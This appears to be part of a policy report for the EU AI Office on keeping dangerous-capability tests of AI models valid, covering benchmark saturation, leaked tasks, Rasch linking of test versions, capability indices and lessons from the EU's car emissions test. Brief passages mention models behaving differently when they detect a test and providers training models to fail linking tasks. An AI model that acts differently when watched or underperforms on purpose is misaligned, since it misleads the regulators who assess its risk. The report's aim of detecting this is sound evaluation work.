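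1. Write the claim in one sentence, naming the model version, the actor, the target and the release condition. List the evidence for each inference between the score and the decision.
2. Give the test to people of known skill. If security specialists do no better than beginners, it probably doesn't measure security skills.
3. Solve every task to confirm that it has a solution. Then run the grading program on attempts that experts have already marked, including clever failures and unusual successes.
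4. Compare scores on public tasks with scores on new variants of equal difficulty, to detect training on the test.
5. Double the elicitation effort and the computing budget for at least one model. If its score rises noticeably, treat the original score as a minimum.
6. Have a second team repeat the test using only the written procedure.
7. Measure people alone, the model alone, and people with the model, and report all three with their margins of error, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends for companies.
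8. For tests of tendencies, run the same tasks with and without signs of a test. If the model's behaviour changes, don't use the measured rate as an estimate for real use.
9. Make one unrealistic feature more realistic, for example by adding a defender to the network. A large change in the score means that the original can't go straight into the risk model.
10. Record a prediction that incident data could contradict, such as more attacks per gang within a year, and set a date to check it.
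11. Ask an outside expert to argue the provider's case against the test, and fix what they find before the provider's lawyers find it.

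## Revising tests as models and risk knowledge change

A test that passes all of these checks can still be out of date within months. The AI Office will have to revise its tests for four reasons, which require different changes.

| Trigger | How the Office would notice | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| AI models outgrow the test | The best models solve nearly every task, including fresh ones | Add harder tasks and link the new scores to the old scale |
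| Tasks leak | Models do much better on the old tasks than on fresh ones of equal difficulty | Replace the leaked tasks, but keep the scale and the threshold |
| The risk model changes | Incidents or experts point to a missing step or actor, or to a wrong weight | Write a test for the new part and check whether the old tests are still needed |
| The world changes | Firms improve their defences, or criminals work differently | Estimate the baseline and the score-to-risk conversion again. The tasks can often stay |

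The first two triggers are easy to confuse because both produce high scores. If a model solves 90% of the old tasks and 88% of the fresh ones, the test has probably become too easy for it. If it solves only 60% of the fresh ones, the old tasks have probably leaked. The laboratory break-ins of summer 2026, which fit none of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios, are an example of the third trigger.

The fourth can reverse a decision even if the test stays the same. In the invented ransomware example, a model that helps gangs get into a firm's network adds $6 million of harm a year, above the $5 million limit. Suppose firms then improve their backups, and the chance that the last step succeeds falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The harm without AI falls from $20.2 million to $13.4 million, and the harm the model adds falls to $4 million. The model and its score have not changed, but the harm it adds is now below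 the limit. Developing harder hacking tasks would waste money here, because only the baseline needs revising.

### How quickly tests wear out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models score close to the highest result anyone has achieved and the differences between them could be chance. They measure this with an index from 0 to 1:

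S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. If a benchmark has 400 questions and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 85%, the index is 0.79 with the square root, which counts as high saturation, but 0.01 with all 400 questions, which is hardly any. The benchmarks rank similarly either way, but only 18% stay in the same category.

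The study also found no sign that keeping test questions private slows saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this finding is little reason for the AI Office to publish its tasks.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, in August 2024, after engineers had filtered out faulty ones, and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers therefore examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve reliably, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 84%. The faulty problems probably caused much of the apparent slowdown.

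Other errors made scores too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model the company checked could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If 30% are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those have checks so weak that an incomplete solution passes, and for others the model may have remembered the answer.

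The AI Office can avoid some of this because its tests are small. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task in SWE-bench Pro, and a contractor with only 60 tasks could have five specialists review every task before the test is first used.

### Repairing or retiring a test

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to retire a benchmark: saturation, leaked answers, an unbalanced mix of answers, many wrong answer keys, tasks that no longer matter, assumptions that no longer hold, and words or labels whose meaning has shifted. In one example directly relevant to dangerous capabilities, reviewers found errors in 57% of the questions they analysed in the virology section of MMLU.

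A benchmark with a few leaked or faulty tasks can often stay in use if those tasks are removed. If its tasks are irrelevant or its assumptions are wrong, San Joaquin and colleagues usually recommend retiring the whole benchmark. Whoever retires it should publish the reasons, the date, an alternative, and advice on how to interpret old results.

The paper includes a plan for the AI Office to regularly review dangerous-capability benchmarks and publish a list of those that providers should no longer use. Providers would have to update their model documentation, and benchmark developers could appeal.

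The plan sets no numerical limits, so the Office would still have to decide how many wrong answers are too many. San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest blocking access to models that providers tested on retired benchmarks. Blocking access would punish a provider for running an extra test, when the Office could ignore the score instead.

Companies are likely to defend flawed benchmarks that make their products look good. With tests of dangerous capabilities, they can have the opposite incentive, because a provider whose model crosses a threshold benefits if someone declares the test faulty. The Office should investigate claims that a test is faulty, but keep the test in force until someone demonstrates the fault.

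### Putting two versions on one scale

When the Office replaces tasks, it has to work out which score on the new version matches the old threshold. Schools have the same problem when they compare scores from different tests. *autopsych*, which describes a tool for analysing tests, gives the example of two 40-question arithmetic tests, one for third graders and one for fourth graders, with ten questions in common. Testers can use the shared questions to measure how much better the older children are and then put the scores from both tests on one scale, which is called linking.

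A common method uses the Rasch model, which Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021), in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, give as:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability of solving a task, θ is the test taker's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty.

Only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b) matters, so testers can set the scale's zero point anywhere. They often set it at the average ability of the group that took the test. If a stronger generation of AI models takes the test, the same tasks get lower difficulty numbers.

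Suppose the shared tasks have an average difficulty of 0.5 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. The shift is −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8, so a threshold of 1.0 on the old scale becomes 0.2 on the new one. Both thresholds are 0.5 above the average, so a model at either one has a 62% chance of solving a shared task of average difficulty. If the Office left the threshold at 1.0 on the new scale, a model would need a 79% chance of solving that task to reach it, and the Office would have unintentionally made the rule much more lenient.

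### What one leaked task does

The calculation assumes that the shared tasks are as hard as they were before. In this example there are five, and the hardest one leaks:

| Shared task | Old scale | New scale, no leak | New scale, task E leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
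| **Threshold** | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The leak lowers the threshold from 0.2 to −0.2, so the Office would act against models that are too weak to justify action. The Office would also conclude that the average model had improved by 1.2 units when the real improvement was 0.8.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If providers train their models to fail task E and its difficulty rises to 2.7, the threshold becomes 0.6, and the Office misses models it should have caught.

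Educational testers call such changes item parameter drift. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* lists exposure of the questions and changes in teaching as causes. The drift is easy to find in this example because tasks A to D each moved by 0.8 and task E moved by 2.8. The Office could drop task E and calculate the link from the other four. But if someone copied the whole file of shared tasks, all five might become easier together, and the Office would need fresh tasks of known difficulty to detect the change, because comparing the five with each other would not show it.

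A link also needs enough shared tasks. Fischer and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 20% of the test, or eight tasks out of 40, but they found in simulations that more are needed when the tasks don't quite fit the Rasch model.

Their simulations had at least 500 test takers, while the AI Office might have 20 models. If each model tries each task once and succeeds about half the time, eight shared tasks give a margin of error of about 0.4 on the link, even if the models' abilities are known exactly. The correct value for the new threshold of 0.2 could then be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) recommends repeating the link for many plausible sets of task difficulties, so that the final result reflects this uncertainty.

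### Using AI models as the link

Unlike a schoolchild, an AI model can take both versions of a test without getting tired or remembering the first. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links sets of questions this way, by having every model answer every question. The Office could keep a panel of open-weight models for this purpose, since no company can withdraw them once the Office has downloaded them. Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best commercial models, so the Office would also need some of those while they are still on sale.

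In one real case, the link between two versions of a test was more complicated than a simple shift. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) includes an audit in which seven models had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's test. If the versions differed only by a shift, a model with twice the time horizon of another on the old version would also have twice the time horizon on the new one. Costa estimates that it would have 2.3 times the time horizon, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6. The discrepancy grows when models are further apart, so a 16-fold difference on the old version becomes about 28-fold on the new one.

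Seven models are too few to measure such a distortion well. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take about 23 to 31 models, or fewer if testers chose models from across the range of scores. Few regulators will have 30 suitable models, so the Office should choose its panel carefully and include several that score near the threshold, where an error would matter most.

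### One scale for many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a larger set, placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by using models tested on several benchmarks as the links. The research group Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*).

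The index adds a slope to the Rasch formula because some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI's steeper slope makes it better at separating similar models, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve. If models gained about 44 points a year, the recent pace on Anthropic's version of the index, their expected scores would rise from 20% to 80% in under four months on ARC-AGI and in about ten months on WeirdML.

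A single capability score doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tasks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, and tries four abilities instead of one. Regulators have even more reason to avoid a general scale, since a model trained specifically for hacking could score modestly on it.

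New benchmarks are also hard to place, because most models score close to zero on them and the method then tends to overestimate their difficulty. The index is unreliable for detecting sudden accelerations in progress. When Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated data without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

The AI Office could build a similar scale for cyber attacks, but the available tests would make this difficult. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% and both Astra models scored 100%. These scores place the network's difficulty somewhere between the models' capability levels, but don't show exactly where. Counting completed steps, or starting some runs partway through, would provide more data for linking the tests to a common scale.

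### When to ask the experts again

Even a perfect link between two versions of a test only makes their scores comparable. The experts' conversion from score to risk still goes out of date. Experts infer a model's other skills from the hardest task it can solve. If developers later train models heavily on similar tasks, a model may solve that task without having those skills, and the old conversion will overstate the risk. If criminals get better software for running the same model, the old conversion will understate the risk.

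Murray and colleagues' estimates cover only the next twelve months, so the Office should renew its own at least once a year. It should renew them sooner if a model solves the hardest task the experts considered, because the curve beyond that point is an extrapolation. A change in the baseline and incident figures outside the range the experts predicted are also good reasons to renew the estimates early.

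The Office wouldn't have to repeat the whole procedure, which takes about eight weeks per scenario. If the only change is in firms' backups, experts need to reconsider only the last steps of the attack. A simulated panel could quickly suggest which other estimates are likely to change, and human experts could then focus on those.

A new panel of experts can change the estimates even if nothing else has changed, as the disagreement between the two groups in the Cybench pilot suggests. The Office should therefore keep some experts from the previous panel and repeat some of the old questions, much as it keeps shared tasks when it revises a test. If the new experts give higher answers than the previous panel did to an old question about a past year, at least part of any rise in their other estimates comes from the change of panel.

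### Comparing predictions with incidents

Murray and colleagues favour numerical estimates partly because they can turn out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the real figures do not change, the modellers know they have to review the model. Reports of AI incidents are still too scarce for much statistical analysis, but a count of successful ransomware attacks could already help, even if no one knows which gangs used AI.

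In the invented example, gangs without AI succeed about 101 times a year. With a model that improves their skills and saves them time, they succeed about 197 times. Suppose police and insurers hear of a quarter of the successful attacks. They should receive about 25 reports a year if AI has made no difference and about 49 if the prediction is right. A count of 30 would be about 50 times as likely if AI has made no difference as if the prediction is right, assuming the count varies only by chance.

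This seems to refute the prediction, unless a smaller share of victims now report attacks. If that share has fallen from 25% to 15%, the predicted 197 attacks would also produce about 30 reports. The Office would need regular surveys of firms to learn how many attacks go unreported. It should also record the expected number of reports before the year begins, or the modellers will be able to explain away almost any result.

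Detailed records can also test individual steps in the risk model. SaferAI's baseline gives a 30% chance that a firm pays the ransom once its data are encrypted, and insurers may know how often firms do. Checking this estimate is faster than waiting for total losses to change, and shows which part of the model to correct.

### From briefings to decisions

The regular briefings that the European Commission is buying through its tender could supply these triggers. A stronger model may require harder test tasks, and a better elicitation technique is a reason to rerun tests that models previously failed. New safeguards may change how many criminals can use a model, which affects the conversion from score to risk. Incidents and new sources of risk can reveal a missing scenario.

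A briefing has little effect unless somebody has to act on it. The Office could end each briefing by recording whether it will keep, repair, replace or retire each test. The contractors who built a test shouldn't make that decision alone, because they may be reluctant to admit its faults or may want to be paid for a new one.

### How the EU replaced its car emissions test

Frequent revision makes it harder for companies to plan months ahead and for regulators to compare scores over time. But a test left unchanged for too long can become misleading, as happened with cars in the EU. The old laboratory test for fuel consumption and CO₂ emissions, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), involved gentle acceleration and low speeds, and manufacturers learned to do well on it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that cars' real CO₂ emissions were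 about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and 42% above them in 2015, so emissions improved much less on the road than in the official figures.

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with a longer and faster test, the WLTP. The legal CO₂ targets still referred to the old test, so for several years authorities used a computer model from the Joint Research Centre to convert WLTP results into NEDC equivalents. New targets based on the WLTP applied from 2021.

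Manufacturers had a reason to interfere with the link. Their later targets depended on their cars' results on both tests in 2020, so higher emissions on the new test would loosen their limits for years. In 2018 the Commission found that manufacturers were declaring WLTP values about 4.5% higher on average than those measured, and that some had tested cars with a low battery or with the fuel-saving start-stop system switched off. The EU responded by basing the calculation on measured values.

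An AI provider would have a similar incentive if the Office converted its threshold by comparing models' results on the old and new versions of a test. The provider would benefit if its models did badly on the old version and well on the new one, because the new threshold would end up too high. The Office should run the comparison itself and rely as much as possible on models it has downloaded.

The new emissions test also needed correcting. Since 2021, new cars have had to record their fuel consumption, and the first data showed that petrol and diesel cars emitted about a fifth more CO₂ than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much, largely because the official calculation assumed that drivers charged them far more often than they did. The EU therefore changed that assumption for new models from 2025. It could keep the laboratory test because the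 main error was in converting test results into estimates of real-world emissions. Similarly, if modellers misjudge how many gangs will use AI, regulators could keep the hacking test and correct that estimate.

### Version records and overlap periods

The car test stayed in use too long, but a test that changed completely every few months would be hard for companies to plan for and for the regulator to defend in court. Regulators don't need to revise every part of an AI test equally often. The limit on harm is a political decision and could stay the same for several years. Experts could update the conversion every year, and contractors could replace leaked tasks at any time without notice, provided the new ones are equally hard. A company can plan around a stable limit without knowing which tasks it will face.

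McGregor and colleagues define a benchmark's reliability for a stated use and a specified length of time, so every version should have an expiry date. San Joaquin and colleagues want the version number to appear with every cited score. The record for each version should list the tasks, the harness, the baseline, the experts' conversion, the threshold and the reason for each change. It should include the harness because a benchmark can change even when its tasks stay the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the group significantly upgraded its harness for that benchmark in February 2026, so earlier and later scores may not be comparable.

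Before a new version of a test replaces the old one, the Office could run both on the same models for about three months. The old threshold would apply until the Office had published the new one and the margin of error in the link between old and new scores. If a model crossed one threshold but not the other, the Office would test it further before deciding. The Office would not keep applying the old test if it were faulty, since nobody should have to comply with a result that the Office knows is wrong.

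At $85 a run, testing a model 60 times on each version during such an overlap costs about $10,000, far less than five months of specialist work on a new network.
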